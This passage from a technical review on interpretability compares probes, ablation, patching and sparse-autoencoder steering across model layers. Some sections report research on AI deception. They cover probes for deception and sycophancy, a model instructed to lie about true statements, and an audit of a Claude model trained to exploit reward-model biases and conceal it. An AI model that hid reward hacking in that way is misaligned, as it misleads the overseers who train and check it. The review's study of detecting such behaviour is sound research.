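Often it does not. In several studies, intervening on a property changed the model's output at layers where a probe read the property poorly, but not at layers where a probe read it almost perfectly. Finding a latent that responds to one property doesn't show how the model uses that property either, because changing the latent can still alter several others in the output.

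### Causal use

A model makes *causal use* of a property at a layer if changing the property's representation there changes what the model does. Neither decodability nor disentanglement measures this, since both depend only on the layer's activations and the property's labels. Suppose two units in a layer each hold an exact copy of a yes-or-no property, and later layers use only the second. The first unit gets a perfect score on the top-1 test, but setting it to zero doesn't change the model's output.

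Researchers test causal use by intervening. *Ablation* removes something from an activation. To remove a direction v of length one from an activation h, they compute

h′ = h − (h · v)v

and let the later layers run on h′. To remove a latent, they subtract its decoder direction multiplied by its value. If the output changes much more than it does after removing a random direction, the model was probably using what they removed.

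*Patching* replaces part of an activation with the same part from a run on a different input, as RAVEL did with a city's country. If the model's answer moves towards its answer for the other input, the replaced part affects the answer. Steering is weaker evidence of use, because the model may not rely on the steered direction without steering.

### A count that is readable in the wrong place

Huang and Chang compared probes with patching in a vision transformer (*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, 2025). It divides an image into square patches and computes a vector for each. An extra vector, the CLS token, gathers information from the patches, and the model computes its answer from it. Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer model to count black squares and rectangles, from one to ten, until it made no errors.

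One of their experiments used an image of a square and a rectangle, and a copy with the rectangle removed. They patched the square's activation from the two-object image into the one-object image, which already contained the same square. If the activation described only the square, the model's object count should have stayed at one. Patching in the middle layers changed it to two. The reverse patch changed the count from two to one.

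| Position | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Count weakly readable, patching changes the answer | Count over 90% readable, patching has no effect |
| CLS token | Count about 90% readable, patching has no effect | Count readable, patching changes the answer |

The pattern held across 20 pairs of images. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention in the middle layers is still moving information about the count from the objects to the CLS token. An object's activation can therefore still affect the answer, while a patched CLS token later receives new information that cancels the patch. By the final layers the transfer is over, so the copy of the count that remains at the object positions no longer affects the answer.

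The middle-layer mismatch may be smaller than it looks, because the probe had to identify the exact count while the patch only had to change the answer between one and two. An activation that represented only "more than one object" would be enough to change the answer, but not to identify the exact count. Results with more objects fit this reading. When Huang and Chang patched a rectangle's activation from a four-object image into an image of the rectangle alone, the answer rose only to two. The final-layer mismatch is more convincing, since the probe could read the exact count there. Even so, patching one object's activation leaves copies of the count at other positions unchanged.

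### A perfect probe at all 32 layers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, tested whether training on images changes how a model reasons about text. In Chameleon-7B, they computed a direction as the difference between the average embeddings of text tokens and image tokens, then ablated it while the model answered text-only questions. Navigation questions asked whether a list of steps leads back to the starting point, and control questions asked for the value of logical expressions.

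| Layer ablated | Change in navigation accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | At most a 6.0-point drop at any one layer |
| 5 | −27.6 |
| 6 | −20.8 |
| 7 | −21.2 |
| 20 (separate run) | +0.8 |

Accuracy on the logical expressions rose by 5.6 points after ablation at layer 5. Causal influence therefore centred on layer 5 and extended at least to layer 7. A dense probe that distinguished navigation questions from logic questions scored 1.000 at all 32 layers, so its scores could not be used to choose a layer for intervention.

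But Zhang and colleagues point out that the two kinds of question use different words, such as "left" and "True", so that probe could have told them apart without any spatial information. They also trained a probe on navigation questions alone to predict whether the route ends ahead of or behind the start. It was 84.2% accurate at layer 5, compared with 67% for always giving the more common answer. They report this probe only at layer 5 for Chameleon-7B, so their results don't show whether the route's endpoint is easiest to read where ablation matters most.

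At layer 5, a probe given only the activation's component along the ablated direction distinguished the two kinds of question perfectly. But its accuracy also averaged 0.982 over layers 7 to 15, so it would have narrowed the search without singling out layer 5.

The ablation result also has a weakness. Navigation questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing should score about 50%, but the model scored 42.0% before the ablation and 14.4% after it. The ablation may have disrupted how the model answers as well as how it reasons about space. Ablating each of 101 random directions had a smaller effect, so general damage alone does not explain the drop.

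In Qwen3-VL-8B, a search for the most readable direction would have missed one that affects the model's answers. At layer 8, this direction distinguished navigation from logic questions with 54.0% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%. But ablating the corresponding directions in layers 0 to 8 cut accuracy on questions about coloured objects from 81.3% to 52.7%.

### Reading and steering the same property

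Chameleon's probe and ablation tested different things. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, using emotion in three models that accept text, sound and images. At each layer, they trained probes for emotion. Separately, they steered the model towards an emotion at each layer and used an outside classifier to score the text it wrote.

| Model | Layers | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for steering |
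|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o | 36 | 10 | 19 |

In Qwen2.5-Omni, steering towards joy at layer 27 worked no better than adding a random direction. Wang and colleagues suggest that the next word is largely determined by then, since the word for the emotion typically enters the 50 most likely next tokens at layer 23. Steering at a single layer raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.15 at layer 18 and by 0.02 at layer 27, about a sevenfold difference. The paper reports a 26-fold advantage for steering in the middle, but that figure compares steering at four layers with steering at one.

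The probe and steering curves were correlated, with coefficients between 0.36 and 0.55. The MiniCPM-o result also deserves less weight, because steering that model at four layers together had no clear effect on joy, so its best single layer for steering is uncertain.

The two layers sometimes coincide. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* found that, in Llama-3.1-8B, deception was easiest to detect at layer 12 and steering it worked best in layers 11 to 15. Sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false claim, was easiest to detect at layer 19, but steering it worked best in layers 6 to 10. The paper measured steering by whether the model judged a transcript to be sycophantic or deceptive, and a shift in that judgement often left the model's own replies almost unchanged.

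Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, found similarly mixed results in speech recognisers. They steered the activations of speaker groups with more transcription errors towards those of groups with fewer. For the speaker's sex in Whisper, the probe did best at layer 9 and steering at layer 23. For age in HuBERT, the probe did best at layer 13 and steering at layer 12. In the settings they retested, steering never cut a group's word error rate by as much as 0.7 percentage points, so small differences could easily change which layer looked best for steering.

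Their work also shows why a probe cannot confirm that an intervention succeeded. When they steered male voices towards female ones at layer 4 of wav2vec 2.0, the next layer's probe classified almost 100% of them as female, up from 8%. By the last layer, the share was 40.6%, compared with 39.7% without steering, and word errors had risen slightly.

### Which latents in a layer affect the answer?

The same problem arises within a single layer, when a researcher wants to know which of its units matter. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for true statements at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. They instructed the model to be deceptive and asked it to label statements "True" or "False".

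One experiment ranked the 16,384 latents of a sparse autoencoder in two ways. The first ranking was by alignment with the probe, |w · dᵢ|, where w is the probe's weight vector and dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction. The second was by how much a tiny change in the latent would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

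They then ablated groups of latents and counted how many answers flipped:

| Latents ablated | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Shared: high in both rankings | Up to 27% |
| Probe-only: aligned with the probe, but not among the most sensitive | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips did not come from garbled output. The shared latents should have some advantage, because Tiwari and colleagues selected them partly for sensitivity, meaning their influence on the answer. But selecting latents by sensitivity alone worked poorly. Ablating the 16 most sensitive latents flipped 5.4% of answers, while ablating 16 shared latents flipped 12.1%. When the researchers ranked latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the difference between shared and probe-only latents narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%.

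None of this means that the probe had found a direction the model ignores. Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of answers, more than removing the 16 shared latents. The trouble comes from judging latents by alignment alone. A latent adds

fᵢ(w · dᵢ)

to the probe's score, where fᵢ is the latent's value, so even a perfectly aligned latent contributes nothing while it is inactive. When Tiwari and colleagues selected 16 latents using both alignment and activity, ablating them flipped 17.6% of answers.

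Nearly all the flips went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the flips did not make the model more honest. The experiment also covers only one layer, so it is evidence about which units matter, but not about which layer matters most.

### Can latents that look separate be changed separately?

If a latent responds to only one property, we might expect changing that latent to affect only that property. *From Isolation to Entanglement* tested this with artificial sentences labelled for voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. In Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, the autoencoders scored high on disentanglement, meaning that most latents predicted one property, but low on completeness, meaning that each property involved many latents.

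The researchers then steered the latent that correlated best with each value of a property, such as positive sentiment. They set it to five times its highest normal activation and used probes on the model's last layer to measure what changed. Their selectivity score is

selectivity = |change in the target| / Σ |changes in values of other properties|

Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and the autoencoder. For positive sentiment, the sum covers eight unrelated values: two voices, two tenses and four subject areas. A selectivity of 0.25 would mean that each unrelated value changed, on average, half as much as the target. Some individual latents had selectivity above 1.

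Interactions between latents were not the cause. Steering two latents together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects.

A latent can respond to only one property and still change others when steered, even if the effects of steering several latents add up. Suppose latent A represents past tense and has the decoder direction (1, 0.4), while latent B represents positive sentiment and has the direction (0.4, 1). The encoder can undo this overlap, so that each latent responds only to its own property. If later layers read tense from the first coordinate and sentiment from the second, adding 5 to latent A raises tense by 5 and sentiment by 2. Adding 5 to both latents raises each property by 7, the sum of the separate effects. The disentanglement score depends on what activates a latent, while the effect of steering depends on the latent's decoder direction and the layers that follow.

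Steering at five times the normal maximum may exaggerate the side effects, and probes on the last layer only indirectly measure what the model would write. The researchers also chose latents by how well they detect a property. Latents chosen by how well they control it might have been more selective, but the researchers could not have identified them from the disentanglement scores.

The study did not compare layers, so it cannot show whether the model uses the property at the layer with the cleanest latents. In RAVEL, though, interventions could change a city's country several layers before they could do so without also changing the city's other attributes. The earliest layer where an intervention has a strong effect may therefore be a poor place to change one attribute alone.

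### Interventions in a layer sweep

A clean unit is a better candidate for a targeted intervention than a dense direction, because a researcher can check what activates it and reject it if it responds to other things. A dense direction may include correlated properties. Using a clean unit therefore makes side effects easier to avoid, but it doesn't necessarily make the intervention stronger. Tiwari and colleagues' full direction flipped more answers than their 16 shared latents, and in CosyVoice 3, a single latent at layer 20 produced laughter despite that layer's low top-1 score. Researchers can only find out whether a unit controls the property, and whether it controls anything else, by intervening at that unit's layer.

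An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered a language model at a layer where linear probes were close to their best. Probes detected the change at the next few layers, but it soon faded and the model's behaviour stayed the same. Steering a range of layers did change the output. Later layers can therefore undo a change to a representation that the model uses. Redundancy can also hide an effect. In HuBERT, hundreds of latents encode a vowel, so removing the best one may do nothing.

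Researchers can first check that an intervention method can change the output in a case where it should. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), researchers steered a model towards a different answer at the position where it was about to answer. None of the 400 answers changed, so they drew no conclusion about causal use from that method. Without this check, they could have mistaken a failed intervention for evidence that the model does not use the information the probe decodes.

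## Which layer should one inspect?

The best layer depends on the purpose. For detecting a property, it is the layer where a dense probe still works on data unlike its training examples. For finding a unit that a person can examine, it is the layer with the best k-sparse score for the property. For changing the model's behaviour, it is the layer where an intervention has the intended effect with the fewest side effects.

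Unfamiliar test data help in choosing a layer for a detector, because many layers often tie near the maximum score on ordinary test data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise harmful requests, using either a layer's activations or a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of them. On held-out requests similar to the training data, using the reconstructions lowered the ROC-AUC by only about 0.002. The drop was 0.04 to 0.05 on requests from other sources, some with new jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's refusals). Two layers that tie on ordinary data could also differ on unfamiliar data. The final score should come from a second unfamiliar dataset, because the best of 30 layers on the first probably leads partly by luck.

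Units need the same check. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, describe a latent in Gemma-2-9B that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with a ROC-AUC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64, and the latent did not fire on the French phrase. The latent may cleanly detect the English words, but it does not represent the idea of a living room. It makes sense to start with k equal to 1, add units only while the score clearly improves, and then look at what else those units respond to.

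Activations often grow with depth, so adding a vector of the same length can disrupt an early layer and barely affect a late one. To compare interventions fairly across layers, it is better to scale the vector to the typical size of each layer's activations and match the level of side effects.

### How do researchers choose in practice?

Many researchers test only one layer or a few, because testing them all takes a lot of computation. As *Model Internals Speak Volumes* points out, a full sweep needs a separate probe for every combination of layer and token position, so 40 layers and ten positions would require 400 probes. A k-sparse sweep of latents also needs a dictionary at every layer.

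The usual rule of thumb is to pick a layer past the early ones, but researchers differ on how far past. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) train their single-layer autoencoders about three-quarters of the way through the model, which they call standard practice. Others use the middle or a point two-thirds of the way through. In CosyVoice 3, which has 24 layers, these rules give layers 18, 12 and 16. A single latent detects laughter well at layers 12 and 16, but nobody has tested layer 18, and the score is much lower by layer 20.

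*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in prose. One language model turns an activation into a short text, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training an autoencoder for every layer is rarely practical because it takes so much computing power. For Gemma-3-27B, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

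Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they generally use a "middle-to-late layer". The public versions listed in Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) read layer 53 of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and layer 41 of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. If the Gemma model is Gemma 3, both layers are about two-thirds of the way through their models.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. They trained the autoencoder on a layer just before the model's midpoint because previous work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. Its descriptions explicitly mentioned reward-model biases, and sometimes named the fictional study from which the model had learned about them. Descriptions from an autoencoder two-thirds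 of the way through the model often mentioned individual biases, but not reward models. An auditor who had used only that later layer could have noticed the biases but missed their connection to reward models.

The choice of layer may also matter for interventions with these autoencoders. When Claude Haiku 3.5 was writing a couplet, the researchers edited the description of its planned rhyme, converted the edited text back into an activation and replaced the original activation with it. This consistently changed the rhyme when they used the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The same replacement had no effect in Claude Opus 4.6. One explanation they suggest is that the plan matters most at a different layer from the one they used.

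Sometimes the available tools determine which layer to inspect. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied layer 19 of the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct because it was the only layer with a public sparse autoencoder. They had the model rewrite its answers to be more and more flattering, or more and more dismissive, and selected latents whose average activity never fell from one step to the next in one of those directions.

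Bohacek and colleagues then checked layer 19 by training dense probes at 11 depths to distinguish sycophantic, neutral and dismissive answers. Accuracy was between 0.945 and 0.973 at every depth, and 0.952 at layer 19. Layers 13 and 15 scored highest, but their lead over layer 19 was smaller than the standard deviation of layer 19's score across test folds (0.041). Layer 19 is therefore a reasonable place for a dense detector. But the researchers were looking for individual latents, and similar probe accuracy across layers doesn't show whether another layer would have had cleaner ones. The share of raw coordinates that changed steadily with sycophancy was also similar at every depth, between 30% and 36%, but this doesn't answer the question either, because those coordinates may be polysemantic.

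### Do sparse autoencoders make better probes?

If latents correspond to meaningful concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data. It might then beat a dense probe when examples are scarce, labels are wrong or the data change. Researchers at Anthropic reported a slight advantage of this kind in detecting misuse related to biology.

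Kantamneni and colleagues tested the idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognising Python code to deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page. In their main experiments, they read the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers. For the autoencoder probes, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples. They compared these probes with methods that used the layer's raw activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks.

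The researchers tested whether autoencoder probes help someone who already has conventional methods. For each task, they selected the best conventional method on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They then added the autoencoder probes to the candidates and selected again. They call this design a "quiver of arrows", where each method is an arrow. It prevents the common mistake of trying many autoencoder probes and reporting the one that happens to do best on the test data.

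With plenty of balanced data, the procedure selected an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding autoencoder probes did not meaningfully improve average performance when the researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples or made one class as rare as 5%. They also flipped up to half of the training labels and compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, and the autoencoder probe had no advantage. On eight tasks with altered test data, such as translated sentences, ordinary logistic regression generalised better overall.

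Kantamneni and colleagues also offer two possible reasons for Anthropic's more favourable result, which are that it came from a single dataset and that the comparison may have been too weak. Anthropic took each latent's highest value across all the tokens of a text, and did the same with each raw coordinate for the dense probe. This suits latents better because individual coordinates have less meaning. When Kantamneni and colleagues pooled latents this way, the share of tasks on which autoencoder probes beat conventional last-token probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they added a dense probe that learned which tokens to attend to, the share fell to 8.7%.

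Smith and colleagues studied one task in more depth and reached a similar conclusion. They probed for harmful intent at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, where they found performance most reliable. The training data combined harmful requests with harmless ones, some of which looked harmful. The unfamiliar test set had 3,850 examples from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and different ways of making harmless requests look harmful.

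The dense probe had a ROC-AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. The best single latent did much worse and could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted the familiar data almost perfectly but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. Partly because of these results, the team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders.

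Both groups still found latents useful for spotting flaws in their data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, because only the harmless requests included questions. They removed such giveaways before the final comparison, which probably helped the dense probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws through latents, but later found them with ordinary probes as well. So these studies are good evidence against using k-sparse autoencoder probes as detectors, but much weaker evidence against using latents to work out what a detector has picked up.

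### Was it fair to use one layer?

Kantamneni and colleagues chose layer 20 because the conventional methods did best there on average. But a commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by the study's two lead authors, argued that for some tasks the model might represent the property with a few latents at another layer but not at layer 20. A k-sparse probe would do badly at layer 20 in that case, while a dense probe could still combine many weak clues. The commenter suggested adding each method at a range of layers to the quiver.

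Someone replying in the same thread called this a "fair point" and agreed that a single layer somewhat favours conventional probes, but said they would be surprised if it made a big difference.

Earlier results suggest that the effect can be large. For laughter in CosyVoice 3, a single latent trails the dense probe at both layers 16 and 20, but the gap is more than four times as large at layer 20. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, a detector built on latents from Gemma-4-26B also did much better at layer 12 than at the default layer. Neither study included the comparison the commenter proposed, but both weaken the assumption that layer choice hardly matters for latents.

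Even at its best layer, though, the laughter latent did not beat the dense probe. Letting each method use its own best layer could shrink the autoencoders' disadvantage without giving them any wins. Searching more layers also makes it more likely that the chosen probe scored well by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues used three dictionary sizes and two values of k, or six autoencoder probes per task. Ten layers would give 60, and with little validation data, the probe with the best validation score might easily fail on the test set.

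The commenter also gave reasons why even a perfect dictionary might underperform at every layer. The model may not represent some properties linearly anywhere, and others may be combinations of many simpler ones. An example could be whether the second half of a text follows logically from the first. Sweeping over layers would not help a k-sparse probe much in such cases.

### Can a layer be chosen without training probes?

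Two methods from 2026 try to choose layers more cheaply or automatically. The first, J-lens loudness, comes from *Model Internals Speak Volumes* and aims to predict decodability. It uses the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a tool that estimates which words an activation inclines the model to produce. Fitting the lens means measuring how small changes at a layer affect the final layer, averaged over many inputs. This gives a matrix J for the layer, and the lens then computes

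p = softmax(WJa)

where a is the activation, W is the model's output matrix and p assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The researcher lists the tokens related to a property, such as "left", "up" and their translations. Loudness is the logarithm of their total probability:

loudness = log Σ p(v), summed over the listed tokens v

The study tested this on two language models that reasoned through small mazes. It used linear probes to predict, from an activation in the middle of the reasoning, which of four moves the model would choose if it had to answer immediately. Random guessing would score 0.25.

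| Model | Loudest layer | Probe accuracy there | Best layer for the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 15 | 0.800 | 17, with 0.818 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 27 | 0.507 | 27, level with 19 |

The loudest layer was a good choice in both models, but accuracy in GPT-OSS-20B barely changed between layers 11 and 20. The researchers acknowledge that taking the middle layer would have worked about as well. In Qwen, they fitted the lens at only nine layers.

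It is also unclear how much the loudest layer depends on the property. For a second property, the layout of the maze, the loudest layers were 14 and 27, almost the same as for the direction of movement, even though linear probes for the contents of the maze stayed near chance. The peak may therefore partly reflect where the lens works best in general.

Loudness was more useful for choosing token positions. Probes were more accurate at loud positions than at random ones in every layer, by 0.12 to 0.16 in GPT-OSS-20B and by up to 0.25 in Qwen. For positions, the measure does seem specific to the property being probed, since the loudness of the maze's layout did not predict how well probes could read direction. Accuracy still tended to rise with loudness after the researchers excluded direction words and the two tokens on either side of each.

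Measuring loudness requires no labels, and one fitted lens can serve for many properties. But loudness would not help in choosing between layers 16 and 20 for laughter in CosyVoice 3, because a dense probe is at its ceiling in both. It would also be hard to measure there, because one would first have to identify the speech tokens that stand for laughter.

### Can the layer vary from token to token?

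ScopeSAE, the method of Zeng and colleagues, drops the idea of one layer for the whole dictionary. For each token, it picks the layer whose activation seems to matter most to the model's next prediction, and it trains a single autoencoder on all the activations picked in this way. The score of layer ℓ is

s = g · h

where h is the layer's activation and g is the gradient of the log-probability of the next token with respect to h. This estimates how far that log-probability would fall if h were set to zero. It is only an approximation, because setting a whole activation to zero is a large change and a gradient describes small ones.

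Zeng and colleagues then standardise each token's scores across layers to correct for differences in gradient size. This can't change which layer is chosen, because subtracting the same number from all of a token's scores and dividing them by a positive number leaves the same layer with the highest score.

They tested the method on layers 3 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The main comparisons were with an ordinary top-k autoencoder at layer 11 and with RouteSAE, which learns to choose layers by how well it can reconstruct them:

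| Measure | ScopeSAE | Top-k, layer 11 | RouteSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents counted as interpretable | 5,319 | 2,916 | 2,784 |
| Coherence of 100 latents, rated from 1 to 5 by GPT-4o | 4.44 | 4.15 | 4.25 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Change in the model's prediction loss | −0.20 | +0.10 | +0.11 |

The first row is weaker evidence of interpretability than its label suggests. A latent counted if its activation exceeded 15 in at least four contexts, which shows that it was strongly active but not that anyone could understand it. The coherence ratings are more relevant, and the advantage there is modest. The last row is unusual because replacing activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions normally makes a model's predictions worse. Here the predictions improved, even though the reconstructions were less accurate than those of the top-k autoencoder.

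Zeng and colleagues also steered the model with latents that were more active in helpful or in harmful responses. GPT-4o preferred the steered response to the original in 62.5% of cases when they amplified helpful latents and in 35.0% when they suppressed them. For the top-k autoencoder, the figures were 26% and 34%, so amplifying its "helpful" latents made responses worse. The top-k method was tested at only one fixed layer, which may explain some of its disadvantage.

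ScopeSAE selects layers by their estimated influence on the output, not by decodability or disentanglement. Its evaluation comes closer to measuring disentanglement, since it covers the quality of single latents and what happens when they change. But unlike a top-1 test, a coherence rating doesn't show whether one latent is enough to detect a given property.

The method could still help a researcher choose which layer to inspect. Of the 100 latents in the coherence test, 87 drew all their activations from a single layer, although they could have combined several. A researcher could find the latent that best detects a property, see which layer it comes from, and then train an ordinary dictionary on that layer to check.

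### Choosing a layer for laughter in CosyVoice 3

The laughter scores from CosyVoice 3 show how these tests can be combined. Dense probes come first because they take little compute. They rule out layers 0 and 4 and leave layers 8 to 23 almost tied. To build a detector, a researcher would compare the remaining layers on new recordings in which the same people laugh, cough and talk. If the layers were still almost tied, layer 8 would be a sensible choice, since the detector could run without computing the later layers.

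The top-1 test narrows the search for a latent to examine to layers 12 to 16. The scores at layers 12 and 16 are too close to separate, and nobody has tested the three layers in between. Layer 8 scores only slightly lower, so it is a reasonable fallback. The researcher would then listen to the clips that activate the best latent at each layer. A latent that also fires on coughs or heavy breathing would be a poor choice even if its score were a little higher.

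Koriagin and colleagues reported steering only at layer 20, so the intervention test remains to be done at layers 12 and 16. A researcher could amplify the chosen latent at each layer while the model reads neutral sentences, and suppress it when the speech prompt contains laughter. Amplifying random latents by a similar amount would be a control. The measurements should include how often the speech contains laughter, how many words remain intelligible and whether the voice still matches the prompt.

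Layer 20 belongs in this comparison despite its low top-1 score, because one of its latents is already known to produce laughter. If steering at layer 20 produced as much laughter as steering at the middle layers, with less damage to the words and the voice, it would be the better layer for steering. Layers 12 to 16 would still be better for finding a latent that detects laughter.
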